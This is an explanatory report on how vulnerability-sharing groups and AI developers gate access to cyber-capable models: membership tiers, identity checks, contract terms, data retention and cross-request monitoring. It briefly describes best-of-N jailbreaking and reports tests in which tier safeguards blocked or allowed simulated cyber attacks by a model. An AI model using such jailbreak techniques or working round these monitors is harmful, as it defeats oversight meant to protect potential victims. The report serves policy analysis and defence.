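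Childs told The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere", as quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*. He based this on the timing of the attacks and on how quickly the attackers evaded a newly released repair. The speed is the weaker evidence, because Kaspersky researchers, writing on Securelist, defeated one of the July repairs by adding a single byte to the attack, so a skilled attacker may not have needed to see the repair in advance. The timing is stronger evidence, but it has other possible explanations. The attackers could have found the flaws independently, or information could have leaked from inside Microsoft, where a team based in China had maintained SharePoint for years, as ProPublica discovered from screenshots of the company's internal work-tracking system.

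Microsoft investigated whether MAPP was the source, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). In August a spokesman, David Cuddy, said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The attacks and the dates of the notices are well documented, and Microsoft attributes the attacks to groups in China. A leak from MAPP is plausible but remains a suspicion.

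Microsoft changed the rules anyway. Members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Instead, they would get a general written description when Microsoft released the fix to the public. Under the current rules, these members get general information six hours before the release. The title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, overstates the change, because Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies as members in June 2026.

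### When national law overrides a member's promise

The new limits respond to a 2021 Chinese rule. According to Claims Journal, the rule requires any company or researcher that identifies a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. A company that has promised Microsoft to keep the flaw secret may have to break either the law or the contract, because an NDA does not override a legal duty. Microsoft can expel a member for breaking the contract, but the state has far more power over a company within its borders.

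It isn't clear that a company "identifies" a flaw when Microsoft tells it about one. If the rule does apply, a member that learned of the SharePoint flaws on 24 June would have had to report them within 48 hours, by 26 June, and the ministry would have known about them 12 days before the repairs came out. With six hours' notice, a member can wait until the repair is public and still meet the deadline, which removes the formal conflict between obeying the law and keeping the flaw secret.

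A government can also press a company informally for information that no law obliges it to give, and can ask before 48 hours have passed. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, welcomed the limits because Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government". Microsoft has reduced what members could hand over, but six hours is still enough time to pass on a warning.

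This conflict is harder for an AI developer to manage. Microsoft decides which flaws to reveal and when, but a member with access to a gated model finds flaws itself, and the developer can't delay the discovery until a repair is ready. A member with a duty to report the flaws it identifies would clearly have to report these. The developer can reliably avoid the conflict only by withholding the model from companies under such a duty.

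### A mailing list without contracts

The linux-distros list serves Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems that different organisations assemble from largely the same open-source parts. When a researcher finds a flaw in a shared part, dozens of distributions may need the same fix at once. The list has representatives of 20 distributions, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Amazon's, and several members compete commercially. A larger version of the list adds four other operating systems, such as FreeBSD.

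In its early years the list had no fixed entry criteria. Its operator, who goes by the name Solar Designer, decided on applications largely from opinions voiced on oss-security, a public mailing list. In 2014 a rejected applicant complained there and asked for clear rules. Openwall, the project that hosts the list, then published criteria (Openwall, 2017). Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* now sets out nine. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation. It must also have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, because early warning is of little use to a slow team. Someone already on the list, or an independent long-standing participant in oss-security, must vouch for the applicant's representative. The discussion of each application is public.

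Requiring a track record and an acquaintance in the group tests applicants better than reviewing company documents does, because it takes into account how they have handled flaws in the past. It also favours incumbents, since newcomers are less likely to have either.

Embargoes on the list may last up to 14 days, but preferably less than seven. Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could move to a Monday or Tuesday, but the current rules do not. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to repair it, though they may withhold an exploit for longer. Openwall publishes how long each embargo lasted, so outsiders can check whether members keep to the limit.

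Within a member organisation, only people needed to repair the flaw, or in rare cases to protect the distribution's own essential systems, may know about it. The rules are stricter than an AMBER label, because members may not tell the rest of their company or their customers, or even ship an unexplained repair early. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, confirmed that recording a flaw in a bug tracker open to all company staff would break the policy. A member that leaks something must alert the list and the reporter at once, investigate, and tell them how far the leak spread and how it will prevent another.

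Members must contribute work as well as keep flaws confidential. The policy assigns specific jobs, each with a main volunteer and usually a backup, though a few backup positions are vacant. For example, Red Hat proposes and develops fixes, Ubuntu reviews them, and Amazon watches public channels for signs of a leak. An access programme could likewise turn a promise to share lessons into a specific task, such as checking whether a finding affects similar software elsewhere.

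The policy has no penalties and no procedure for removing a member, but the operator has unsubscribed people who stopped contributing. Solar Designer (2013), in *(linux-)distros membership changes*, removed the representative of Frugalware, a small distribution, at his own request after he had handed his security work to a colleague who was not active in it. Solar Designer (2019), in *independent volunteers on distros list*, removed two well-known researchers, Tavis Ormandy and Jason Donenfeld, for inactivity and thanked them for their help. Removing idle members is sensible even when they have done nothing wrong, because every extra recipient is another person who could leak a secret. It is less certain how the list would treat a member that leaked on purpose.

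### An early exploit that may not have been a leak

On 30 April 2026 Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. He called it Dirty Frag. The embargo was due to last until 12 May, but on 7 May, before a patch was available, somebody else published an exploit. This could easily have been mistaken for a leak from within the group. LWN's *Dirty Frag* reports that Kim then released his own account at the request of the linux-distros maintainers, so that defenders would know what they were facing.

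Kim described the other person as an unrelated third party, and The Record's *Dirty Frag* could not identify them at the time. A developer known as Trevor later said that he had been studying a related flaw and had worked out the exploit from public changes to the kernel's code. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* accepts this account. The account is his own, but it is plausible because an informed reader can sometimes infer a flaw from its repair.

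Most suspicions of a leak depend on the timing of an attack, and such coincidences make timing weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group shares 1,000 secret flaws, that members leak 10 of them, and that outsiders independently discover another 10 before the repairs are out. An early attack then has an even chance of coming from a leak. If AI tools help outsiders discover 90 instead, only one early attack in ten comes from a leak, even though members leak as many flaws as before. Such tools are already used on this kind of software. The security company Theori found a closely related kernel flaw, Copy Fail, with the help of its own AI system.

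### What developers of gated models can borrow

Short embargoes work for both groups because a repair usually exists, or nearly does, by the time members hear of the flaw. A member with a gated model, however, may find a flaw that the maintainer doesn't know about. The linux-distros rule for kernel flaws offers a partial solution. The finder must tell the kernel's own security team first, wait for the repair, and only then tell the list. A developer could set the same rule for its members, so that only the finder and the maintainer know of a flaw until a repair is ready, and other members learn of it in the last few days of the embargo. But the wait for a repair has no natural limit. In a 2023 discussion on oss-security, Solar Designer put the usual delay for processor flaws at 3 to 12 months or more, far longer than his list accepts.

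Kernel maintainers may also be unable to warn selected members. A Hacker News comment quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, as writing in May 2026 that his team could not notify anyone ahead of time without having to tell everyone.

Microsoft's practice of giving less trusted members less detail would be useful when one member finds a flaw that affects others. A hospital can block a type of network traffic without seeing the exploit. But the finder already has all the detail, so limiting it protects only against leaks by those who hear of the flaw later. The practice also works only if turning a general description into an exploit takes time and skill. A gated model may supply much of that skill, which would make a written description alone more dangerous in a member's hands than it was in 2012.

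A developer could make leaks easier to trace than the 2012 case number did by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a file, with harmless variations that identify the recipient. This would catch someone who posts the file unchanged, but a more careful leaker could rewrite the code, compare copies with another member, or just say which part of the program to look at. An AI developer has better evidence in one respect, because its records can show which accounts discovered a given flaw. However, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for only 30 days by default, and an attack may come months after the discovery. Even complete records would not show whether a member's employee later told someone about the flaw, or whether an attacker found it independently with a different model.

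The threat of expulsion depends on being able to trace leaks. DPTech lost its membership after a leak that included a recognisable file. The suspicions of 2021 and 2025 rested largely on timing, and no culprit was publicly named. A member that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear expulsion, however valuable its membership. The threat is even weaker if a government is behind the leak, because the member company loses its access while the government keeps the information. Expulsion is still useful against carelessness, since careless people rarely hide the evidence.

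A rule based on jurisdiction doesn't require proof of who leaked, so Microsoft could restrict its Chinese members in 2025 without a case against any of them. But innocent companies lose access along with guilty ones, and their customers get protection later. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, considered two of the older Chinese members reasonable choices for Microsoft, while other experts said that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. Jurisdiction is also a crude measure of where information goes, because a company based in an approved country may employ engineers in a restricted one, as Microsoft did with SharePoint. A developer would therefore have to ask where the model's users work as well as where the applicant is registered.

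## Who is admitted, and how are they checked?

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mostly for the importance of their software. It now takes applications and checks each applicant's identity and purpose, much as OpenAI has done since February. Admission to programmes for biologists also depends on the applicant's institution.

### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

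Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, partly to fill gaps in the project's coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on.

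Anthropic's stated criterion was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Because the criterion concerns the code, a small nonprofit can qualify if its software runs on enough machines. An attack on a single water utility could hardly affect 100 million people, but an attack on a company that makes control software for hundreds of utilities might. Admitting that company helps all its customers that install the repairs.

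The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic did not explain how it counted, or whether "affected" covers both someone whose bank's website goes down for an hour and someone whose hospital loses power. It applied the figure only to most members. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. ENISA mainly advises governments and companies, so Anthropic probably considered more than the reach of an organisation's own code.

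Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but the June announcement did not list those requirements. The closest public guide is the list for Specialized Access, the tier of the current programme that Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into. It includes company-controlled devices with malware protection, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. The original members may have faced different requirements.

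### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic opened its three-tier Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. It expected many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for the lowest tier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The Spanish version of the announcement in NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* gives regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples of eligible organisations. Few such organisations would have met Glasswing's test of importance.

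The table below follows the help page that Anthropic had published by early December. A red team is a group that simulates attacks on its own organisation or on a client. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password. Phishing-resistant MFA uses proof that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in.

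| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals such as open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Organisations only: testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Organisations only, if they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking suspected flaws | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
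| Identity checks | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number | Business verification, plus evidence of testing work | Business verification, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Login security | MFA, and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived API keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, company accounts and devices, and no API keys in Anthropic's console | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on |
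| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos may keep it for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible members store the data in cloud systems they control. A security company that wants to use the model for its clients needs a separate approval for each service, and a named company officer must sign off.

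An applicant for Red Team Access must prove that it does offensive testing. An established testing firm needs one of four credentials: authority to issue CVE numbers (the standard reference numbers for publicly known flaws), full membership of FIRST, a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number, or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply public information about its services and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

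A CVE credit is evidence that a firm is skilled and has responsibly reported at least one flaw, but it reveals little about how well the firm protects its own secrets. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. It may still turn down a firm that meets the criteria.

Anthropic checks the organisation and the person who applies, while the organisation largely vouches for everyone else. The organisation's administrator can add users up to the tier's limit without a new application. In the two upper tiers, those users must belong to the team named in the original application, and the organisation attests that it carries out background checks. Defense Access has neither condition and can include developers and other employees who do some security work. Anthropic's console enforces some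 login rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that admitting the wrong organisation to the Red Team tier would matter much more than admitting it to the Defense tier. Help Net Security reports that the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage simulated cyber operations and ran each one five times under each tier's safeguards. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 (68%). That is practically the same as the 67.6% it achieves with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

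An impostor with Defense Access could keep trying until an attack was not blocked, but repeated blocks might attract attention. An impostor with Red Team Access could use nearly all of the model's ability to carry out attacks of this kind. Anthropic still blocks Red Team members in real time from actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware, though nothing in these tests triggered a block at that tier.

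Anthropic also considers whether someone could force or persuade a member to pass on what it gets from the model. In October it listed reasons for refusing an applicant, including the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert capabilities or compel access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Microsoft handles a similar risk in MAPP with a fixed rule that gives some members later notice, whereas Anthropic weighs it case by case. This allows for exceptions, but applicants can't tell in advance how much their location will count against them.

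Specialized Access now includes organisations that Anthropic chose on different grounds. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test highly critical systems and describe work that it cannot do with Red Team Access; operating critical infrastructure is not enough on its own. Glasswing members move into the tier without a new approval for the models they already use, and Anthropic picked many of them for the code they maintain. A power company that joined Glasswing in June could therefore have Specialized Access, while a similar company that applied in December would probably get Defense Access.

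### OpenAI's Daybreak

Individuals, enterprises and governments apply to Daybreak by different routes. Enterprises apply inside OpenAI's products, and an administrator must approve and submit the application. Governments use a separate form, though there is no separate tier for them. OpenAI begins its intake form by asking whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supporting one. OpenAI also requires members to be willing to answer further questions after admission.

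When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee admission. The table combines this overview with OpenAI's setup instructions for individuals and the conditions for GPT-6 Cyber in its troubleshooting guide.

| | Blue, for individuals | Blue, for organisations | Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
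|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults with an eligible paid plan, in regions where Daybreak is available | Enterprises and governments | Organisations, with a few individuals admitted as exceptions | Red organisations with separate approval for this model |
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking flaws and repairs | The same | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | The same as Red |
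| Identity checks | Individual identity verification | May take place through an organisation-level review | Stronger verification | Additional approval and a check of the security setup |
| Data retention | Approval does not include zero retention | The same | The same | Projects with zero retention need a separate safety-processing setup |
| Login security | A physical security key and a second secure sign-in method. Existing users had until 1 October to comply | Requirements set when the organisation joins | Separate requirements set when the organisation joins | API requests only from approved internet addresses |

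The hardware key prevents someone who steals a verified security researcher's password from using the researcher's approval, which an identity check cannot do. Individuals who turn off the required account protection can lose access, and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI disables password and text-message logins for these accounts, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back.

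Verification can also fail because of a technical fault. OpenAI found one in its process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. It invited those users to reapply but did not promise to readmit them. OpenAI did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been refused, so the error may have been harmless.

OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they cover. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers and changes only the safeguards. OpenAI's approach limits what someone wrongly approved for Blue could do, but if Astra refuses a legitimate request from a hospital's security team, the team must either switch models or qualify for Red.

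OpenAI has added higher levels of approval as its models have improved. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered general approval for defensive work and said that the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber might need further approval. An organisation now needs Red approval for specialised models and another approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI can therefore try a new model with a few Red members before offering it to the rest.

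### Why biologists face different checks

A member approved for cybersecurity cannot use that approval to get help with hazardous biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company was still blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model in August. It announced the life sciences programme in September, when it released Mythos 5.1, and said it had developed the programme with the US government. The programme was invite-only that month, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but Anthropic has since invited life science researchers to apply.

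OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance and safety, including its biosafety and security controls. The terms of another OpenAI programme, for biology research, limit members to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" work described in their approved application. Permitted uses include vaccine development, public health work and biosafety research. Scientific education qualifies only under institutional supervision. The applicant also makes formal promises on behalf of the institution, so a false answer could put the institution in breach of contract.

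The emphasis on institutions makes sense because biology lacks the clearest test in cybersecurity, where a penetration tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to the attack. Nobody can give similar permission for a question about how a virus infects human cells, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning harm. A developer can instead ask whether a university or company knows about the project and supervises the work. A hacker may need only a laptop, but much biological work happens in laboratories that the institution can inspect.

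An institution with good biosafety rules can still employ someone who asks the model about something unrelated to the approved project. The developer may also know little about each user. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate team plan for scientists in which the company verifies a principal investigator (the head of a research group), who can then add the rest of the laboratory. That is convenient for an ordinary subscription, but a developer that did the same for a gated biology model would rely on the principal investigator to judge who in the laboratory could be trusted with it.

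### What each method of selection misses

Choosing organisations by importance keeps the group small and gives the model to those whose repairs protect the most people. It screens out obscure companies with convincing websites. But an important organisation can still be careless with secrets or slow to repair flaws, so Anthropic needed security requirements as well. Large organisations also tend to have more employees who could leak something.

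Importance is also a poor guide to who should be admitted when many small organisations make the same mistake. Suppose 2,000 small hospitals each serve 60,000 people and have all misconfigured their remote login systems. Together they serve 120 million people, but none is important enough to be admitted on its own. Giving the model to the company that wrote the login software might not help, because the fault lies in how the hospitals configured it.

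Checking identity and purpose lets such hospitals apply. It screens out people who won't reveal who they are and companies that exist only on paper, and it makes misuse easier to trace. It is much less effective against security professionals with bad intentions or real companies that are careless. Purpose is especially hard to verify, because for the lowest tier Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own description of its work. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so honest ones can find better evidence, but dishonest ones can also improve their story. OpenAI's support staff do not reveal the checks behind a failed verification, which makes the system harder to game but means an honest applicant may never learn what went wrong.

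These errors matter more as a programme grows. Suppose one approved member in 10,000 is hostile. A group of 200 would have about a 2% chance of including one. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At the same hypothetical rate, a programme of 300,000 would include about 30 hostile members. Stricter checks could reduce that number but would also turn away more legitimate defenders. It therefore makes sense to limit what the model will do in the largest tier, as Anthropic does by blocking most attempts at a full attack under Defense Access.

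Developers can also use an organisation's importance to decide who gets help with the cost. OpenAI offers Daybreak access credits to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. On the form accompanying *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, it asks what the applicant's organisation protects. Misjudging an organisation's importance wastes some of the subsidy but need not admit a dangerous user, because applying for credits does not guarantee access to a model.

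Outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a developer has checked a particular member. The Tech Portal reported that Data Ingenious, an Indian company that runs an email platform, announced in November that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. The company did not disclose its tier, so its customers don't know whether Anthropic verified only its registration and a description of its security work or also examined its record of offensive testing.

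## What must a member do, and not do, with the model?

A member must keep the information in its application accurate, use the gated model only for authorised security work, restrict it to staff who need it, and report suspected misuse. OpenAI sets out these duties in a public contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which supplements its ordinary agreement with business customers. OpenAI can't easily check whether members comply with most of these duties. It relies heavily on monitoring the model and on making members liable for the harm they cause.

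The wording discussed here dates from 9 August 2026 and may have changed since. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported the new Blue and Red tiers a day later, and OpenAI has renamed the application form after Daybreak. The main limits still applied in November, when OpenAI's overview of Daybreak ruled out resale, access for outside users, and tests of systems that a member neither owns nor has permission to test. In June OpenAI wanted members to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work, but it has since loosened this rule so that members that use the API can keep that work in a separate project within their account.

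### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

A member guarantees that its answers on the application form are correct in every respect, and it must tell OpenAI in writing when they change. This prevents an organisation from relying on an approval that no longer fits it, for example after a maker of surveillance software buys an approved testing firm. OpenAI could learn of such a sale from the news or a company register, but it would probably miss a less visible change, such as a security team taking on a different kind of work. OpenAI treats a false answer or a missed update as a material breach of both the addendum and the main agreement, so the member could lose its ordinary OpenAI services too. The person who submits the form certifies the answers only to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. The member's own guarantee has no such allowance, so even an honest mistake breaches it.

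Members may use the model only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security purposes, and only through their own personnel. Without the second limit, an approved company could act as a front for one that OpenAI would reject. OpenAI can see which accounts send requests but not who employs the people using them, so a colleague is more likely to notice a breach than OpenAI is. The addendum does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether contractors count. Anthropic, however, says that if an organisation relies on outside testers, the testing firm should itself apply to the programme.

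OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse includes unauthorised access, exploitation, theft of credentials or data, destructive software, lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network) and help for sanctioned entities. Penetration testers routinely do several of these things, so the addendum exempts authorised testing, along with research and education. The exemption does not apply if the work enables real-world harm, targets live systems without authorisation or gives someone practical help with abuse. In its overview of Daybreak, OpenAI adds that exceeding the permission a member has received is also abuse. A tester hired to attack a company's website therefore can't continue into its payroll system, even if the model finds a way in.

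Requests to the model may reveal an attack, but not whether the system's owner agreed to it. The owner would know, but only if it noticed the intrusion. OpenAI can require further documents, which could include the owner's written permission, as a condition of continued access. It can also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

The addendum makes a member responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and API keys. Only staff with a valid need may have access, and the member may not share or sell the model's capabilities to third parties without OpenAI's prior written consent. OpenAI's ordinary terms already prohibit buying, selling or transferring API keys. The ban on selling capabilities goes further, because it also covers a website that forwards strangers' questions to the gated model. Its users never hold a key, but they benefit from an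 approval they might not have obtained themselves. OpenAI has a fair chance of detecting such a website, since its traffic would concern many unrelated targets, but less chance of noticing two colleagues who share a login.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on for particular roles or projects. These technical controls support the staff limit because they can keep out employees who don't need the model, but they do nothing about an approved employee who uses it for the wrong purpose.

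A member must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use by its own staff for a purpose that OpenAI has not approved. Early notice lets OpenAI block a stolen key before the thief does more damage. But the member may be the only one that knows about the theft, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that the member had kept quiet. The addendum does not protect members from suspension when they report their own mistakes, so they may hesitate to report them, as utilities do with NERC.

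The financial terms are unusually strict. If someone uses a member's credentials in violation of the addendum and an outsider brings a claim against OpenAI, the member must defend OpenAI and cover what OpenAI owes (an indemnity). The addendum also removes the main agreement's limits on the customer's liability, but not any limits on OpenAI's own. By contrast, IT-ISAC's members have a low cap on their liability.

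Suppose a thief steals a hospital's API key and uses it to attack a retailer, which recovers $5 million from OpenAI. Since the hospital is responsible for all activity under its key, OpenAI could arguably reclaim the full $5 million from the hospital, even if the hospital's only fault was losing the key. But a court might not treat the thief's actions as the hospital's violation. The retailer would also first have to show that OpenAI was liable, which could be difficult.

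Removing the cap on liability also gives large members a stronger reason to be careful than it gives small ones, because a member can pay only what it has. A large bank has a great deal to lose, whereas a five-person testing firm would go bankrupt long before it repaid $5 million. For small members, the threat of losing the model probably has more effect than unlimited liability.

### Extra limits on government users

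The August form had additional terms for what OpenAI called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users could use the model only for defensive work that supported an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or protected infrastructure that a government had validated. They could not use it for offensive operations. An intelligence agency, for example, could not use it to break into a foreign ministry's email, even if its own country's law allowed this.

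The terms also excluded general corporate security, commercial product development and resale. These exclusions mainly affect contractors. A defence company admitted to protect an army network could not use the same access to check its own payroll system or improve a product it sells. Otherwise it could gain a commercial advantage from an approval it received for public work. The government client can judge better than OpenAI whether a contractor has kept to its mission. But a client that ordered an offensive operation has no reason to report it, so OpenAI would have to detect that kind of breach itself.

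OpenAI exempts government entities from the indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to one, which leaves suspension as the main sanction against them. Private contractors don't get this exemption. OpenAI may have revised these terms, since Daybreak has no separate government tier.

### What Anthropic prohibits

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with a stated malicious intent.

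Permission does not appear to lift these bans. Under OpenAI's definition, a bank that wants to test whether its website could survive a denial-of-service attack could argue that the test is authorised because it owns the website. Anthropic's list has no such exception. An absolute ban is easier to enforce, since Anthropic doesn't need to find out who owns the target, but it rules out some legitimate tests.

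Like OpenAI, Anthropic limits ordinary approval to internal work. It counts independent bug bounty research as internal, where someone looks for flaws in another company's product under that company's published rules. The same research would count as external if the researcher did it for a client.

### Why developers want to keep members' data

Anthropic retains Mythos traffic for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the variations. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a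 related problem to reporters, in which someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

Stored traffic also helps reveal stolen credentials, which played a part in some of the recent misuse described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If an account that has only ever examined one hospital's code starts probing a foreign bank, the change stands out against its earlier traffic, whereas a single request to probe the bank might look like ordinary penetration testing.

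But the stored traffic can also describe flaws that nobody has repaired. Suppose members find 1,000 flaws a month and each takes three months to repair. About 3,000 flaws are then unrepaired at any time. A developer that deletes data after 30 days has details of only about 1,000 of them, but those would still be very valuable to a spy or a dishonest employee.

The developer could also hold details of some flaws for more than 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to keep data past that limit for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. Working exploits are among the outputs most likely to trigger a safety flag, so they may be among the data Anthropic keeps longest.

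By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic also offers eligible organisations encryption with keys they manage themselves. These measures should deter curious employees, but a member still has to trust Anthropic to run them properly. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and OpenAI's services agreement requires a customer's explicit agreement before OpenAI uses the customer's content to improve its services.

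In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI might limit its more permissive models where it had less visibility, including under no-retention settings.

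### Monitoring without reading the data

Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns across requests while the member keeps control of the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one called Private Safety Processing. The data stays on infrastructure the member controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted, with keys only the member has. When automated checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but not the content. The member receives the full alert and can choose to share more. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can also keep the data in the member's cloud account, but they send alerts to the member, whose staff review them.

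Anthropic's design works well when the member is a victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen, because the victim has every reason to stop the thief. But a company deliberately attacking others would receive the alert about its own attack. Anthropic could still block some of the company's requests as they arrived, and it may receive other signals that it did not describe in its announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic promises only that no human review on its part is required.

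Under OpenAI's design, the company would at least learn that something serious might be happening. For a Red member, however, an authorised attack and a criminal one could be given the same category and severity, and OpenAI might be unable to tell them apart unless the member agreed to share the content. A legitimate testing firm might then have to choose between revealing a client's secrets and risking suspension.

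OpenAI was using its system with GPT-6 Cyber by mid-November, but Anthropic's was not yet generally available in early December. Because of this delay, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can currently use the Cyber Verification Program on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude. Bedrock does not support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic requires by default.

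### A security firm tests a client's network

Suppose a hospital pays a security firm with Daybreak Red approval $40,000 to test the hospital's network and write a report. The firm's staff use the gated model to find a flaw in the remote login system and write an exploit to confirm it. Whether this is authorised use depends on what the hospital permitted, who operated the model, and whether the developer had approved work for clients.

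The hospital can authorise tests only of systems it controls. If the login system connects to a supplier's server, the supplier must agree before the firm attacks that server. Otherwise the attack is cyber abuse under OpenAI's definition, even if the firm meant to help and the hospital told it to go ahead.

Selling the report is different from selling access to the model. OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the model's output, but the addendum forbids them to share or sell access to the model's capabilities. If the firm's staff run the model and give the hospital only their report, the hospital has bought a test result. But the firm is reselling the capability if it gives hospital employees a website where they can type their own prompts.

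The firm also needs the developer's approval for client work, even though the August addendum alone arguably allows the test because the firm's own personnel carry it out with the owner's permission. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work, expressly excludes "externally offered security services", and directs companies that serve clients to the Daybreak Partner Program. That programme includes managed services, in which OpenAI expects the partner's trained staff to operate the model while customers receive the outcome. ITPro reported in June that partners could also use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their security products.

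Anthropic sets a similar limit in more detail. Even if the firm had separate approval for client work, its staff would have to review each report before delivery. The hospital could never prompt the model or see its raw output, so attaching an unedited transcript to the report would break the rule. To apply, the firm must confirm six security commitments and accept a further contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

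| What happens | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has the hospital's permission and approval for client work, and delivers a report reviewed by its staff | Authorised use | Every required party has agreed, and only the firm's staff use the model |
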